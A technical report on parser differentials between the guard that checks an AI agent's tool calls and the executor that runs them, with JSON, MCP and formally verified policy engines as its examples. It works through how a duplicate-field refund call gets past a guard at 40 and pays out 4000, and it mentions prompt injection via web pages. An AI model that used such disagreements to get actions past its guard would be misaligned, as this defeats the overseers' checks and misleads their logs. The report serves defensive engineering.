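# Parser differentials between a language model's output and the tool call a verified policy checks

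## From model text to executed action

A parser turns a sequence of bytes into a structured value or rejects the sequence. When two parsers accept the same bytes but return different values, the disagreement is called a parser differential. Security researchers know the problem from web servers and their proxies, signed XML documents and certificate checking. It can now also arise in AI agents, programs in which a language model carries out a task by operating other software. The model produces only text, so other programs must read that text, decide whether to permit the action it describes and carry the action out. Each of these programs may use its own parser.

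Some developers place a policy engine between the model and the software it operates, and some policy engines come with a mathematical proof that they decide correctly. The proof covers the request as the engine reads it, but parsers outside the proof determine whether the software runs that same request.

### Tool calls and the formats that carry them

A tool call is a request by the model to run a named function with given arguments. The developer declares the available functions, each with a name, a description and a list of arguments, and the model responds to a prompt with either prose or a call. OpenAI's *Function calling*, a guide for developers, includes the examples of reading a customer's account details and issuing a refund for a lost order. The model does not run the function. In the interface that Anthropic documents for its models, the application extracts the arguments, performs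 the operation, such as a database query or file write, and sends the output back to the model.

The arguments usually travel as JSON (JavaScript Object Notation), a text format for structured data. *The JavaScript Object Notation (JSON) Data Interchange Format* (Bray, 2017), the internet standard for JSON, defines an object as an unordered collection of name/value pairs. Each name is a string, and each value can be a string, a number, true, false, null, a list or another object. A conforming parser must accept every text that follows the grammar and may accept others. Two conforming parsers can therefore disagree about a malformed text, with one accepting it and the other rejecting it, a kind of disagreement called a split.

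JSON Schema is a companion language for stating which JSON values a program expects. A schema for the arguments of a refund function might read:

```json
{"type": "object",
 "properties": {"order_id": {"type": "string"},
                "amount": {"type": "number"}},
 "required": ["order_id", "amount"],
 "additionalProperties": false}
```

The last line forbids any field that the schema does not name. Without it, an object with extra fields still passes.

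Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared set of message formats that lets an agent use tool servers written by other people. Its messages follow JSON-RPC 2.0, a convention for requesting an operation from another program in JSON. *Tools* (2026), the part of the MCP specification that covers tool calls, describes how a client first asks a server for its list of tools, each with a JSON Schema for its input, and then sends a `tools/call` message with a tool's name and an object of arguments.

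The guard allows or denies a tool call before it runs, and the executor reads the call and carries it out. The guard may be a policy engine, a filter that searches outgoing calls for forbidden content, or a person who clicks a button. The same MCP specification recommends that a person always be able to deny a call and that the client show that person the tool's inputs first. Parser differentials can also affect a human guard, because a program must parse the call to display it.

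### One refund, stage by stage

Suppose a customer requests a refund on order A17. Company policy lets the agent refund amounts below 500, and the model selects 450. These figures come from AWS's *Policy Overview*, which documents a commercial guard for agents. A rule there permits a refund only if `context.input.amount < 500`, and the sample call is for 450. *Oops!... I Parsed It Again* (Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz, 2026) traces the path of such a call through the components of a typical agent. Real systems merge or omit some of these components.

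The model writes tokens, short pieces of text, one after another. The refund is only text within a longer output, and no program has parsed any of it yet.

The inference server, which runs the model and answers requests over a network, parses the output first. It must find where the call begins and ends, then separate the name from the arguments. According to *Tool Calling*, the documentation for the open-source inference server vLLM, the model generates freely in "auto" mode and a parser extracts calls from the raw text, so the arguments may be malformed or violate the schema. If the developer forces a call or sets a strict option on a tool, vLLM constrains the generation itself. According to NVIDIA's *Tool Calling & Reasoning Parsing*, the serving system Dynamo can be configured to parse calls itself or leave parsing to the engine underneath it. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *"LLM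 Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target*, point out that parsing settings determine which attempted calls count as valid, and recovery settings determine whether software repairs or retries the rest. If software repairs a call at this stage, later components receive text the model did not write.

The server also rewrites. It packs what it extracted into a new message in the provider's format, and many interfaces deliver the arguments as a JSON document inside a string:

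```json
{"name": "refund",
 "arguments": "{\"order_id\": \"A17\", \"amount\": 450}"}
```

A program that parses this message gets a name and a string. To read the amount, it must also parse the string, as must every later component that receives the call in this form. OpenAI's interface works this way, but Anthropic's returns the arguments as a JSON object, so the program can read the amount after parsing the message once.

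The call may next pass through a gateway, which companies use to send requests to several model providers through one address. Because the providers' formats differ, the gateway parses the call and rewrites it in another format. The new text can differ from the old in spacing or character escaping. It can also lose content. Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz note that components that parse and rewrite a call remove repeated names. Such a gateway makes an ambiguous call unambiguous by keeping only one of its readings.

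The client library, often together with an agent framework, parses the arguments inside the application. OpenAI's sample programs use each language's usual parser (`JSON.parse` in JavaScript, `json.loads` in Python and `json.Unmarshal` in Go), so applications in different languages that follow the guide will read the same string with different parsers. The library or framework then looks up the tool and often checks the arguments against the schema. Some also perform schema coercion, which means changing a value to fit its declared type, or filling in or dropping fields, while applying the schema. If the model had written the amount as the string `"450"`, coercion could turn it into a number. For a tool on an MCP server, the library then writes the call again as a `tools/call` message.

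The guard parses that message. Its policy doesn't refer to MCP messages, so an adapter has to convert the raw tool call into the form the policy uses. In AWS's product, the guard sits in a separate gateway between the agent and the tools, and the adapter builds a request for Cedar, a policy language. It takes the user's identity from a login token, the action from the tool's name, and the context from the arguments. Cedar compares the refund amount, 450, with the limit of 500 and allows the refund, and the system logs the decision. Even this simple conversion involves choices. Cedar has no floating-point numbers, and its decimals allow only four places, so an adapter can't represent 449.99999 exactly and would have to round it or reject it.

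Some intermediaries read a request's headers instead of parsing the tool call's arguments in its body. Under the July 2026 revision of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), clients copy the tool's name, and any arguments the server has marked, into those headers. A gateway may then act on the headers while the server executes the call in the body, so the proposal behind the change requires servers to reject a request if the two do not match. The proposal's rationale cites the security risk of components that rely on "different sources of truth".

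The executor, for instance an MCP server, decodes the arguments into its own data structures. It is often written by a different team than the guard, and in a different language. It also commonly rewrites the arguments by inserting them into a database query, a file path or a command. A database then parses the query. If the refund tool starts a command-line program instead, a shell may parse the command and split it into an argument vector, the list of separate strings that an operating system passes to a program at startup.

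A hop is a step where one side writes the call and the other parses it. The refund of 450 went through six hops between the model and the database, and the policy checked only one of the six parsed versions.

### The same bytes, two amounts

With 450 written once, all the readings agree. A toy case shows how they can come apart. Suppose the arguments arrive at the guard in this form, and the guard, once it has approved the call, forwards the bytes unchanged:

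```json
{"order_id": "A17", "amount": 40, "amount": 4000}
```

If a refund call contains the amount field twice, first as 40 and then as 4000, a guard that keeps the first value finds it below the limit of 500, approves the call and logs a refund of 40. An executor that keeps the last value pays 4000, eight times the limit. An auditor who reads only the log will not see the overpayment.

Neither program has a bug according to its own documentation. Microsoft's *JSON path expressions*, part of the manual for the database SQL Server, states that the function `JSON_VALUE` returns only the first match when a text contains duplicate properties. The manual for Python's JSON module states that it ignores all but the last pair for a given name. A guard that looks up the amount with `JSON_VALUE`, in front of an executor that uses Python's module, would reproduce the toy case. Bray's standard advises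 unique names but does not require them, so it does not settle which program is right. Tests of each program alone would pass because the fault arises only when the two are combined.

The order of the copies also matters. If the guard kept the last copy and the executor the first, the guard would deny this call, and the customer would not get the refund of 40 that the executor would have paid. With the same programs but the two numbers swapped, the guard would approve 40 and the executor would pay the larger amount. A split is usually less harmful than a differential, because a call that either component rejects does not run, provided that the guard denies whatever it cannot parse.

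Duplicate names are only one source of disagreement. Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz gave identical bytes to 17 configurations of parsers and schema validators, and most pairs disagreed on some inputs. Two official MCP libraries differed in which inputs they accepted. These tests looked for disagreement, so they show that it is common among components but give little evidence of how often ordinary traffic triggers it. It has already occurred in software that people use. They cite a security advisory for an AI gateway in which the policy log recorded ALLOWED for one call while the backend ran another.

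### Failures with other causes

Even when the parsers agree, an agent can pay out the wrong sum for reasons unrelated to parsing.

The model may choose the wrong call, such as refunding 450 when the customer is owed 45, either by mistake or because a web page it read contained hidden instructions. The guard and the executor both parse the amount as 450, and the policy permits it. The remedy is a stricter policy, a guard that can look up what the customer is owed, or a better model.

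A tool may also behave differently from its documentation. If the function `refund` also closes the customer's account, the guard has approved exactly the call that ran, but the policy's author was mistaken about its effect. MCP addresses one version of this problem by requiring clients to treat a tool's annotations (optional notes on its behaviour) as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server.

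A call that passes the check can still violate the policy by the time it runs. When the guard looks up order A17, 450 may still be refundable. If someone then refunds the order by hand, the executor pays a second time. The call still means what it meant when the guard checked it, but the order has since changed. Programmers handle such races with locks and database transactions, or by repeating the check at the moment of payment.

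A stored copy of the bytes helps to tell these cases apart. An engineer can run the guard's parser and the executor's parser on it, without a model, tool or live database, and compare the two values. If the values differ, the system has a parser differential, even if something else also went wrong. The test requires the bytes as they reached each component, so a log that holds only the guard's parsed version is not enough.

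### What a proof about the policy leaves open

Formally verifying a policy means proving that a statement holds for every request the policy could receive. For the refund rule, the statement might be that the policy never permits a request with an amount of 500 or more. Software usually finds or checks the proof. AWS, for example, uses automated reasoning to find policies that permit too much or too little.

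The theorem describes a request as a structured value with a single `amount`, so it doesn't cover model text that contains two amounts. By the time the proof applies, a parser has already picked 40, and the theorem holds for that value. The parser and the adapter belong to the trusted base, the parts of a system that a proof assumes correct and does not check. The proof also assumes, without checking, that the executor will read what the guard read.

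How much a parser differential matters depends on what the model can be expected to write. Developers install a guard so that safety does not depend on the model behaving well, and it is consistent with that goal to assume that the model can emit any text, including malformed calls and repeated names. OpenAI describes conformity to the schema as "best effort" unless the developer turns on strict mode. Models behaved better than this assumption in tests by Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz. Ten models put no repeated or disguised names into the call itself where the researchers could observe it, but they did copy such names verbatim into an argument that contained JSON text, which a later component might parse.

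That result may be a sensible reason to worry less about the outer call in a system with no verified component, which is likelier to fail in other ways. In a verified system, however, if the theorem covers every request but the parsers agree only on the texts models usually produce, the guarantee covers only those texts, and a new model or an unfamiliar document can change which texts are usual. Constraining generation narrows the range of texts the model can produce, but a gateway further along can still rewrite the call. The builder needs a guarantee that, for any byte sequence the guard lets through, the executor will read the same call that the guard approved.

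## What must hold for a verified policy to govern the executed call

Let b be the bytes of a tool call as they reach the guard. The guard's parser g and the executor's parser e each turn b into a call or reject it. The adapter counts as part of g, so the policy refers to g(b). P is the set of calls the policy permits, and D is the decision procedure, which takes a call and returns allow or deny. In the refund example, P contains the refund calls with an amount below 500.

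### The missing premise

The proof about the policy engine establishes that, for every call a,

```
if D(a) = allow, then a ∈ P
```

where ∈ means "is a member of". The system runs e(b) whenever D(g(b)) = allow. Putting g(b) in place of a gives g(b) ∈ P, but g(b) is only the call that the guard examined. The policy governs what runs only if, for every b,

```
if D(g(b)) = allow, then e(b) = reject or e(b) ∈ P
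```

This premise depends on e, so no work on D can establish it. In the refund call with two amounts, D is correct, but g(b) has the amount 40 and belongs to P, while e(b) has the amount 4000 and does not belong to P.

As Bratus, Patterson and Shubina (2015) explain in *The Bugs We Have to Kill*, a correctness proof shows that if one condition holds before a piece of code runs, another holds afterwards. If the first condition is false, the proof gives no information about what the code will do. They conclude that the parser has to establish the conditions on which the rest of the proof relies.

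*If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (2026) similarly requires a guard at a tool boundary to ensure that both the credential and the policy's plan allow every exchange that takes place. The paper applies this requirement to single calls. The requirement extends to a whole run only while the schema, the policy, the link between agent and identity, and the trusted data behind each decision stay within the paper's stated assumptions. The premise above has the same limits. It treats P as fixed when the decision is made, and it does not rule out ten permitted refunds of 450 in a row.

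### Agreement or rejection

Checking the premise directly would mean checking it again after every change to the policy. A stronger condition leaves the policy out. For every b that g accepts,

```
e(b) = reject or e(b) = g(b)
```

This is sufficient. Suppose D(g(b)) = allow. If e rejects b, nothing runs. Otherwise e(b) = g(b), and g(b) is in P by the proof, so e(b) is in P too. The argument also requires that the guard deny anything it cannot parse.

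Requiring the guard and the executor to read the same call is stricter than the premise. If the guard reads an amount of 40 and the executor reads 45, both calls are within the limit, so the executor breaks no rule. But the log is wrong, and if the company later lowers the limit to 42, the same disagreement becomes a violation. The stricter requirement keeps the log accurate and still works when the policy changes.

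A split in which only the executor rejects the call denies service but does not run a forbidden call. For example, the log shows an approved refund, but the customer receives nothing. Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz exclude splits from their threat model when the only effect is denied service. This reasoning assumes that rejection has no side effects. An executor that starts work before it has read the whole call might pay the refund before it detects a missing closing bracket. If an executor passes text that its parser rejects to a more forgiving parser, e must represent both parsers together.

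Safety here means only that no forbidden call runs. If the executor rejects an approved call that would have revoked a former employee's access, the former employee keeps that access. A builder who cares about such calls needs the executor to report rejections, so that the log does not record a rejected call as completed.

### Agreement on only the fields the policy reads

Formally, the parsers don't have to produce equal calls, as long as they agree on the part that the policy reads. The refund rule reads only the amount, so agreement on the amount is enough for that rule. Let r(a) be the part of a call a that the policy reads. Suppose D depends only on r(a), and r(e(b)) = r(g(b)). Then if D allows g(b), it would also allow e(b), and the proof guarantees that e(b) is in P.

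A verified policy can fail in practice when a field it doesn't read changes the effect of the call. Suppose the refund tool also accepts a currency. The guard and the executor both read the amount as 450, but the guard reads the currency as US dollars and the executor reads it as one worth three dollars a unit. The executed call satisfies the policy, which limits only the number, and the customer receives the equivalent of 1,350 dollars. Whoever wrote the policy assumed that every amount was in dollars. If the parsers had agreed on the currency, the policy would still have allowed the call, but the log would have shown the currency, and a reviewer or a second filter could have noticed it.

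The problem is worse if an adapter drops fields that the policy never mentions. Then g(b) has no currency, P is a set of calls without currencies, and the theorem does not apply to the call that the executor runs.

Checking only the fields in the policy may not be enough. Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz write that a disagreement becomes an attack only when the guard's decision depends on it, but in one of their own tests, a field that the guard never examined changed the command that a tool ran.

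It can also be hard to tell which fields a policy reads. A rule may read the customer's country only for amounts above 100. Another may test whether a field is present, in which case the parsers must also agree on whether it is present. Each edit to the policy can add more fields. The weaker condition is safe if the builder can also show that the unread fields do not affect what the policy is meant to limit, as with a free-text note that the tool only stores. This requires analyzing the tool itself, which is often more work than making the two calls equal.

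### Sending the executor the guard's reading

So far the guard has forwarded b unchanged. It can instead discard b and write out the call that it approved. Let s be a serializer, a function that writes a call as bytes. The executor then receives s(g(b)), and it is enough that, for every call a that D allows,

```
e(s(a)) = a
```

The guard computes a = g(b), and D allows a, so a is in P. The executor runs e(s(a)), which equals a, so the executed call is also in P. As before, if e rejected its input, the call would not run, but the policy would not be violated.

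This round-trip condition is much easier to satisfy than agreement on all inputs. It applies only to approved calls, each in the single spelling that s produces, so g and e may parse any other text differently. In the call with two amounts, the guard keeps 40, s writes one amount of 40, and the executor pays 40. The correct amount may have been 4000, in which case the customer gets the wrong sum, but the policy has checked the call that ran.

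The condition also implies that s never writes two different approved calls as the same bytes. If s(a) = s(a'), then a = e(s(a)) = e(s(a')) = a'. A serializer that rounds amounts to two decimal places violates this. For example, the guard approves 499.999, the serializer writes 500.00, and the executor pays 500.00, which the policy forbids.

The parser in the formula has to be the executor's. Developers often test that a library can read back what it wrote, which shows only that g(s(a)) = a. If the library writes 3 April as 03/04 and reads dates with the day first, that test passes, but an executor that reads the month first will schedule the refund for 4 March.

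### Calls that pass through several hops

Suppose n hops follow the guard's decision. Hop i has a serializer s_i and a parser p_i, and the last parser, p_n, is e. It is sufficient that at every hop, for every approved call a,

```
p_i(s_i(a)) = a or p_i rejects
```

Each hop either preserves the call *a* or drops it, so by induction the executor runs *a* or nothing. This assumes that each component passes on the value it read, though it may read and write that value in different formats, as a gateway does.

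Hops before the guard do not matter for safety. If a gateway in front of the guard changes a refund from 450 to 4000, the guard checks 4000 and denies the call. If the gateway changes it to 45, the customer gets too little, but the policy permits the refund.

A gateway can hide a disagreement between the guard and the executor behind it. Suppose a call contains repeated fields, and the guard would keep the first while the executor would keep the last. If the gateway keeps only the last, neither receives a repeated field, so no test of the complete system reveals the disagreement. It appears if the company later removes the gateway, or if an update makes the gateway forward calls unchanged, even though the guard and executor are the same as before. *Layer Order Semantics for Automata-Based Cybersecurity* (2026) formalizes the corresponding case for pairs of web servers that disagree about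 where a message ends. In its model, the disagreement reaches the back-end server only because no step in between rewrites the message. The paper also proves that all the parsers it considers find the same end if the message declares its length in at most one way.

Errors can also cancel out. Suppose a component in front of the guard mistakenly divides amounts by 100 and the executor multiplies them by 100. If the model requests a refund of 4000, the guard checks a refund of 40 and the executor pays 4000. An engineer who compares the model's text with the final payment finds no difference, although the guard checked the wrong amount. The builder therefore has to compare the values at each step, and in particular those in the call the guard checked with those in the call the executor ran.

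### Language-theoretic security

Security researchers have found other software in which the same premise fails. In 1998, Thomas Ptacek and Timothy Newsham showed that an intrusion detection system, which watches network traffic for signs of attack, can miss attacks when it reassembles packets differently from the computer it protects. In 2009, Dan Kaminsky, Len Sassaman and Meredith Patterson found more than 20 parser differentials among libraries that handled X.509 certificates, which are used to verify a website's identity. A certificate authority could read one name in a request and sign a certificate in which a browser would read a different name. On Android phones, the program that checked an app's signature and the program that installed the app once read different contents from the same package. The fix eventually included using one parser for both.

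Language-theoretic security, or LangSec, is a research programme that treats such failures as one problem with a single remedy. According to its website, *Language-theoretic Security*, developers should treat a program's valid inputs as a formal language, meaning a precisely defined set of texts. The code that handles input should be a recognizer for that language, accepting the texts in the set and rejecting all others. It should finish checking the input before any other code uses it.

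Sassaman, Patterson and colleagues set out the theory in *Security Applications of Formal Language Theory*, a 2011 technical report that a journal published in 2013. They describe communication with an encoding function E and a decoding function D, and treat messages M for which D(E(M)) ≠ M as the danger. With s as the encoder and e as the decoder, the round-trip condition holds when no such message exists. They exclude cases in which the decoder recovers M but the receiver then does something unexpected, because the fault is in the receiver's behaviour, not its parser.

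Parse tree differential analysis finds disagreements between two implementations by giving them the same input and comparing their parse trees, the structures that parsers build from the text. The order of a differential is the number of translations between formats that the message goes through. A differential between two implementations of one format is of order zero. If a component translates the message into another format in between, the differential is of order one, and each further translation adds one. Differentials are of higher order when a tool call goes from the model's own notation to a provider's JSON and then to an MCP message.

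Two of their principles apply directly to guards. Components that exchange messages can be secure together only if their parsers perform equivalent computations on the input, and a format should need no more computing power to parse than its purpose requires. They are sceptical of adding a monitor to a weak system, because the monitor must reproduce the system's handling of input. This criticism applies to any guard that parses a call separately and forwards the original bytes. They have a higher opinion of tools that rewrite network traffic to remove its ambiguities, which resemble a guard that forwards s(g(b)).

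Momot, Bratus and colleagues, in *The Seven Turrets of Babel*, turned the theory into a list of seven faults that a code reviewer can look for. One is shotgun parsing, in which checks on the input are scattered through the code that acts on it, so the program processes part of an invalid input before it finds the error. An executor with this fault breaks the assumption that a rejected call has no effect. The list also includes incomplete specifications, differing interpretations of one format, and permissive processing of invalid input.

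Momot and colleagues recommend processing input in stages. A program first parses a general format such as JSON into an internal value, then checks that value against a complete schema, and only then acts on it. It should reject input with a missing end marker rather than add the marker. If developers have to support a client that sends malformed messages, Momot and colleagues advise adding those messages to the specification so that every parser handles them by the same rule. For an agent, this would mean documenting any repair of the model's output as part of the format.

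To estimate the benefit, they reviewed 47 vulnerabilities reported in the encryption library OpenSSL between January 2015 and June 2016. They judged that a design without the seven faults would have prevented 35 of them. They attributed 13 to shotgun parsing, 11 to processing invalid input, and none to an overly complex format. The review supports complete recognition of input before use, but it gives no direct evidence for the programme's limit on complexity. That limit depends on a theoretical argument about which parsers a program can compare.

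### Which parsers a program can compare

A problem is decidable if some algorithm answers every instance correctly in finite time. Whether it is decidable that two parsers accept the same inputs depends on the kind of machine the format requires. A finite automaton has a fixed number of states and no other memory. A pushdown automaton adds a stack, which lets it match nested brackets to any depth. A pushdown automaton is deterministic if it never has to choose between two possible moves. Context-free grammars are sets of rules that describe the same formats as pushdown automata. A grammar is ambiguous if it gives some text more than one parse tree.

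| What describes the format | Example | Is equality of accepted inputs decidable? |
|---|---|---|
| Finite automaton | A letter followed by digits, such as A17 | Yes |
| Deterministic pushdown automaton | Nested lists in brackets | Yes |
| Unambiguous context-free grammar | Palindromes | Open problem as of 2023 |
| Any context-free grammar | Expressions such as 8 - 4 - 2 without a rule for grouping | No |
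| Turing machine (any program) | A format with embedded scripts | No |

Comparing two parsers can take too much computation even when the problem is decidable. *Leapfrog* (2022) is about proving that two parsers for network packets are equivalent. Such parsers are finite automata in principle, but the paper estimates at least 10^38 configurations for one simple example. That is far too many to list, so the paper represents large sets of them symbolically.

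Géraud Sénizergues proved around 2000 that equivalence of deterministic pushdown automata is decidable. *Equivalence of pushdown automata via first-order grammars* (2018) reports that the best known upper bound on the running time grows faster than any tower of exponentials of fixed height. Momot and colleagues concede that the procedure is hardly practical for software developers. They still recommend going no further than this class of automata, because in their view the result shows that mechanical verification is possible.

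The early LangSec papers are slightly wrong about where grammar equivalence becomes undecidable. Sassaman and colleagues treat unambiguous context-free grammars as deterministic, and the companion article *The Halting Problems of Network Stack Insecurity* lists equivalence as undecidable for everything beyond deterministic grammars. But most unambiguous grammars are not deterministic, as *Why the equivalence problem for unambiguous grammars has not been solved back in 1966?* (2022) points out, and whether their equivalence is decidable is an open problem. *Multiplicity Problems on Algebraic Series and Context-Free Grammars* (2023) also lists it as open. The correction makes little difference to a builder, who still has no known procedure for deciding whether two such grammars are equivalent.

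A more serious difficulty is that the table does not cover the guard's agreement condition, which allows splits but requires equal values wherever both parsers accept. Checking this condition is undecidable for deterministic pushdown automata. This follows from the fact, which Sassaman and colleagues mention, that no algorithm can always tell whether one such machine accepts everything that another accepts. Given any two such machines, A and B, we can build a guard that accepts the texts A accepts and reads each as a refund of 40, and an executor that accepts the texts B rejects and reads each as a refund of 4000. A deterministic pushdown automaton for the texts B rejects always exists, so both parsers stay within the class. They disagree on some text exactly when A accepts a text that B rejects. An algorithm that could check the agreement condition for every such pair could therefore always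 tell whether B accepts everything that A accepts.

Some narrower classes avoid the difficulty. In a visibly pushdown automaton, the input symbol alone determines whether the machine adds to its stack or removes from it. For example, every opening bracket might add an entry and every closing bracket remove one. The stacks of two such machines grow and shrink together, so an algorithm can run both at once and determine whether they ever accept the same text. *Validating Streaming JSON Documents with Learned VPAs* (2022) applies such automata to simplified JSON documents, assuming that the set of field names is finite and that names within an object are distinct.

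These results concern grammars and abstract machines, but a parser in Python or Go is an ordinary program. Rice's theorem implies that no algorithm can decide every non-trivial question about what arbitrary programs compute. A simple grammar for JSON does not make two JSON libraries comparable unless each demonstrably follows it. For this reason, Momot and colleagues recommend generating parsers from the grammar.

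### Same inputs, different values

Two parsers can accept exactly the same texts and still return different values. For example, suppose two programs cut a text into tokens, always taking the longest token that fits. The first has the tokens a and b, and the second has a, b and ab. Both accept exactly the texts made of the letters a and b, but given "ab", the first returns two tokens and the second returns one.

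Linguists and computer scientists call two grammars weakly equivalent if they accept the same strings, and strongly equivalent if their parse trees also correspond, as *Intrinsic Verification of Parsers and Formal Grammar Theory in Dependent Lambek Calculus* (2025) explains. The refund with two amounts shows that even strong equivalence may not be enough. Both parsers can follow the same JSON grammar and build the same tree, with both amounts in it, and then pick different amounts. Comparing the grammars would not reveal this difference, so g and e in the agreement condition have to include every step up to the final value.

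Theorists use transducers, automata that write output while they read input, to model programs that return values. *On Equivalence and Uniformisation Problems for Finite Transducers* (2016) states that equivalence of finite-state transducers is undecidable in general but decidable for deterministic ones. *Equivalence of Deterministic Top-Down Tree-to-String Transducers is Decidable* (2015) proves that it is also decidable for a class of deterministic machines that turn trees into text, which resemble simple serializers. A parser should return one value for each input, so it is reasonable to require determinism. Real parsers also convert numbers, normalize characters and look up names, which may not fit these models.

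*Certified Splitting* (Nidhögg, 2026) gives a procedure that separates the two kinds of disagreement for tokenizers that take the longest match and whose tokens finite automata can describe. If two such tokenizers differ, the procedure returns either a text that both accept but cut at different places, or a text that only one accepts. The first is an example of what this report calls a differential, and the second is an example of a split. A builder could use the procedure for the lexical part of a format, but it does not cover nesting or the meaning of the tokens.

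### Objections to the programme

Many practical formats are not obviously context-free. For example, a message may begin with the length of the part that follows, which the parser needs to find the end. Ganty, Köpf and Valero (2016) show in *A Language-theoretic View on Network Protocols* that the difficulty depends on whether the length field has a fixed size. If the length can be arbitrarily large, no finite set of context-free grammars can describe the format, even if the text must satisfy all of them. If the field has a fixed size, the format is regular, meaning that a finite automaton can recognize it. The automaton grows exponentially with the size of the field, while a context-free grammar grows only linearly. They also built a validator for a large subset of HTTP from grammars and regular expressions. It accepts or rejects messages but extracts no values, so it does not address the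 disagreements described above.

Lucas, Anantharaman and Smith note in *Seventy Years of Parsing* that most practical formats have some maximum size and are therefore finite, so a parser could in principle look up each input in a table. The table would have more entries than there are atoms in the universe. A 64-kilobyte limit on tool calls would likewise make every comparison decidable in theory without making it any easier to carry out. The class of a format is therefore a poor measure of how much effort a comparison takes.

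*Langsec & authentication*, a post to a cryptography mailing list, objected that name/value pairs, which JSON uses, are safe only if the names are unique, and that this requirement seems to push the format beyond context-free grammars. This is a problem when names can be arbitrary, because the parser must then track every name it has seen. A schema that allows only a fixed list of fields avoids the problem. For the refund tool, the parser has to track only whether it has seen `order_id` and whether it has seen `amount`, which makes four possible states. Momot and colleagues likewise consider JSON acceptable only if developers avoid complex dependencies between its parts.

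JSON's nesting is easy to parse, but JSON parsers still disagree because the standard leaves choices open, the kind of fault Momot and colleagues call an incomplete specification. *CBCL* (2026), a proposed language for messages between agents, restricts its syntax to deterministic context-free languages because each of these has an unambiguous grammar. It also defines a canonical form for messages to handle differences in serialization and encoding that the grammar does not remove.

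Using a memory-safe language does not rule out parser differentials, because a differential need not involve a memory error. Languages such as Java and Rust prevent most of the memory errors through which malformed input used to take over programs. But as Bratus points out in Farrow (2020), *Interview with Sergey Bratus*, memory safety does not stop a program from acting on data that its author did not expect. Bratus adds that the code that writes messages deserves as much attention as the code that reads them, and the round-trip condition supports this view.

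Developers also object that strict parsers break systems that now work. Internet developers have long been advised to be liberal in what they accept, and a server that rejects slightly malformed messages loses customers whose software sends them. Strict parsing is probably less disruptive for an agent than for a public server, because the agent can return the error to the model and ask for a new call. That still takes an extra attempt, and some models may fail repeatedly.

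In practice, hardly any development team can prove two independent parsers equivalent. LangSec's early work suggests a way around this. Dejector, a 2005 tool by Robert Hansen and Patterson, used PostgreSQL's own grammar to check database queries before they ran. Sassaman and colleagues note that other validators of the time used different grammars from the databases they protected and offered no proof that the two matched. However, Dejector was tied to a specific revision of the PostgreSQL parser, so upgrading the database also required upgrading Dejector.

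## What verified policy engines prove and what they trust

In 2026 several research groups published guards for AI agents that come with machine-checked proofs or automatic checks of the policy. Each leaves some code between the model's text and the tool outside the proof. A builder can find out what such a guarantee covers by asking four questions:

1. What does the theorem state, and under which conditions? The conditions may appear only in an appendix or a section on limitations.
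2. What kind of object does the theorem cover? It may hold for every text, every parsed call or every plan.
3. Which code builds that object from the model's output, and does the proof cover this code?
4. What does the tool receive once the guard allows the call, and which code reads it?

Many papers assume complete mediation, meaning that every call passes through the guard before it runs. Even then, the tool can interpret a call differently from the guard.

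### Agenra

*Agenra* (Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) describes a guard for tasks in which an agent uses up its permissions as it works. In the main example, an agent must send the public fields of a private report to Alice once. The policy requires the message body to come from a function called Sanitize, which selects the approved fields. The recipient must match the address that a designated directory lookup returned. A failed attempt still counts, so the agent cannot retry.

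The model writes a call such as `Send(body=s, recipient=a)`, where `s` and `a` are handles, or names for results that the system has stored. It uses these handles instead of writing out the report and the address. A Python program maps the handles to identifiers and passes the call as JSON to a separate process written in Lean, a programming language that can also check proofs. The Lean process looks up the stored values, checks them against the policy and deducts the attempt from the quota. If it allows the call, the Python program runs the mail tool.

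Lean checks proofs about selected functions of this process. The authors prove some further results by hand or for simplified companion models. In words, the main theorems state that:

- two lists of permissions, the user's and the application's, both cover every effect of an allowed call, and no permission exceeds its quota;
- if the policy requires an argument to come from a certain function, the argument's handle leads back to a successful result of that function;
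- if a call needs a reviewer's approval, it runs only after using up one unused approval for exactly that operation and those arguments;
- if a change to the permissions meets certain conditions, the new permissions still allow every sequence of calls that the old ones allowed.

These theorems all concern calls that a program has already parsed. The formal model represents a call as a record of the agent, the operation, its source and destination, the earlier results it depends on, the concrete JSON arguments and the handle behind each argument. The text that the program parsed to build this record does not appear in the theorems.

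Shivakumar and colleagues list the code they trust, which includes the Python code that translates policies, maps handles and dispatches calls; the transport and decoding of JSON; and Lean's compiler. They add that Python "must invoke exactly the operation and arguments Lean checked". This is the premise missing from the previous section, and they assume it without proof.

Python calls the tool with arguments recovered from the handles, so the tool does not parse the model's original text again. If that text is ambiguous, Python chooses one reading before the check, and both the Lean process and the tool depend on it. Python and Lean can still disagree, because Lean keeps its own copy of each stored value, received as JSON. If they decoded a long account number differently, Lean would check one account and Python would pay another. If the tool runs on a remote server, Python must also serialize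 the call again, which adds a hop that the proofs do not cover.

The authors tested the trusted Python code indirectly. In one experiment, based on a quota change in an open-source app builder, they replayed sequences of calls through the Lean process and through a reference version written in Python. Across 4,272 replays, the outcomes matched separately written equations and the final contents of a database. A dispatcher that regularly passed the wrong arguments would probably have failed this test. But the paper reports no replays with JSON that had repeated names or was otherwise ambiguous, so the experiment provides little evidence about parser differentials.

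### LeanGuard

*LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) checks every proposed call against a policy written in Lean. The rules can refer to the history of the task as well as to the call. For example, a rule can require that the agent looked up an order before changing it, or that a condition has held ever since a certain event. Temporal logic deals with such statements about the order of events.

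The policy language has three kinds of rules. A permit authorizes a class of calls, a requirement adds a condition, and a forbid blocks a call outright. The guard decides as follows:

```
allow  if and only if  at least one applicable permit holds
                       and every applicable requirement holds
                       and no applicable forbid holds
                       and no evaluation error occurred
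```

The paper defines the meaning of each rule separately from the code that evaluates it, using an existing Lean library for temporal logic. It then proves that, for every formula and history, the code returns true exactly when the history satisfies the formula under that definition. The main theorem extends this to the full decision by proving that, for every policy and context, if the guard returns allow, the context satisfies the four conditions above. Lean checks the proofs when a developer builds the policy, so the guard doesn't have to construct a proof for each call.

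A context consists of the parsed call, facts about the world, and the guard's recorded history. An adapter builds it by taking a snapshot of the database, validating the arguments and deriving the facts that the rules need, such as whether the customer owns the order. Sankar and colleagues trust this adapter. They conclude that the agent cannot cause a change that the policy denies if the facts are accurate and every consequential call passes through the guard. They note that the guarantee is only as good as the written policy, and that it does not cover the step that turns a conversation into a record of the customer's consent.

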